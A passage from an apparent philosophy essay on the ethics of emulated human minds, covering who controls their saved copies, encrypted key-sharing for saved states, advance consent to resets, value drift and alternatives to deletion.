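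Whoever holds a person's saved copy also has power over that person. An employer could threaten to erase the last five years of an emulated accountant's life, or choose the most obedient of her 500 saved states and claim to be restoring her true self. A thief could start a second copy and mistreat it. Linssen and Koene imagine a virus that tortures an emulated person until somebody pays a ransom. They also point out that outsiders could fairly easily read an emulation's memories and mental states. They suggest the law could give emulated people ownership of the hardware they run on, as other people own their bodies.

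Owning the hardware would not be enough if the operator kept a backup elsewhere. One remedy would be to encrypt each saved state and divide the key among the person, a relative, a court, an auditor and the operator, so that any three of them could unlock it together. The operator could then not reset the person without the agreement of two others, and the person could not block a reset that the relative, the court and the auditor all thought necessary. Encryption would not stop anyone from using an unencrypted copy made earlier.

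### Consent in advance

Before the scan, the person could agree to future resets. Bradley and Saad doubt that consent could justify Emma's treatment, partly because the process that shapes her mind starts before she can consent to it. That objection doesn't apply to an adult who decides to be uploaded, because the operators have not yet had any control over their brain.

Two of Bradley and Saad's other objections still apply. Consent has to be informed, and they think stronger evidence of it is needed when a treatment would normally be very harmful and mainly benefits others. Doctors ask more of someone offering a kidney to a stranger than of a patient who needs a routine operation. By this standard, an employer who wants loyal staff would need much stronger evidence of consent than an engineer who wants to repair a fault the person had always feared. They also point out that someone who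 consents at one stage may no longer consent after their psychology has changed a great deal.

Value drift makes a later refusal hard to interpret. If the emulated doctor refuses a reset, the faulty reward model may be part of the reason, because it has made dishonesty bother her less. But she may also refuse because she has two friends and a garden that her saved self has never seen. She could have these good reasons even if her values had drifted, and a rule that ignored her refusal because of the drift would ignore them too.

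The usual argument for letting an earlier self overrule a later one comes from stories like Ulysses and the Sirens. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. His case was easy because the song was short and he could thank the crew afterwards. If operators restore an upload from a ten-year-old copy, the person who begged them to stop is no longer there to thank them. The restored person may be grateful, but remembers nothing of what the later self lost. Parfit's nobleman asked his wife to hold his later self to a promise about land, and losing land is a much smaller loss than losing ten years of life.

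Advance consent to a reset seems most convincing when the reset covers a short period and engineers have identified a fault that the person specifically asked them to repair. It is much weaker when the operators want to erase decades because the person's opinions have become inconvenient. In cases between these two, a court could give the later self a lawyer and require the operators to first try repairing the fault without a reset.

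Operators may not need to delete anyone to keep authority with a mind they trust. They could start a fresh copy in the doctor's job and let the existing doctor retire with her memories and friends. She would lose her authority over patients, as a surgeon with failing eyesight does, but she would go on living. The operators would have to pay to run both doctors, and the two would have to decide which of them owned the house. Anyone planning regular replacements could set money aside for this before hiring the first copy.
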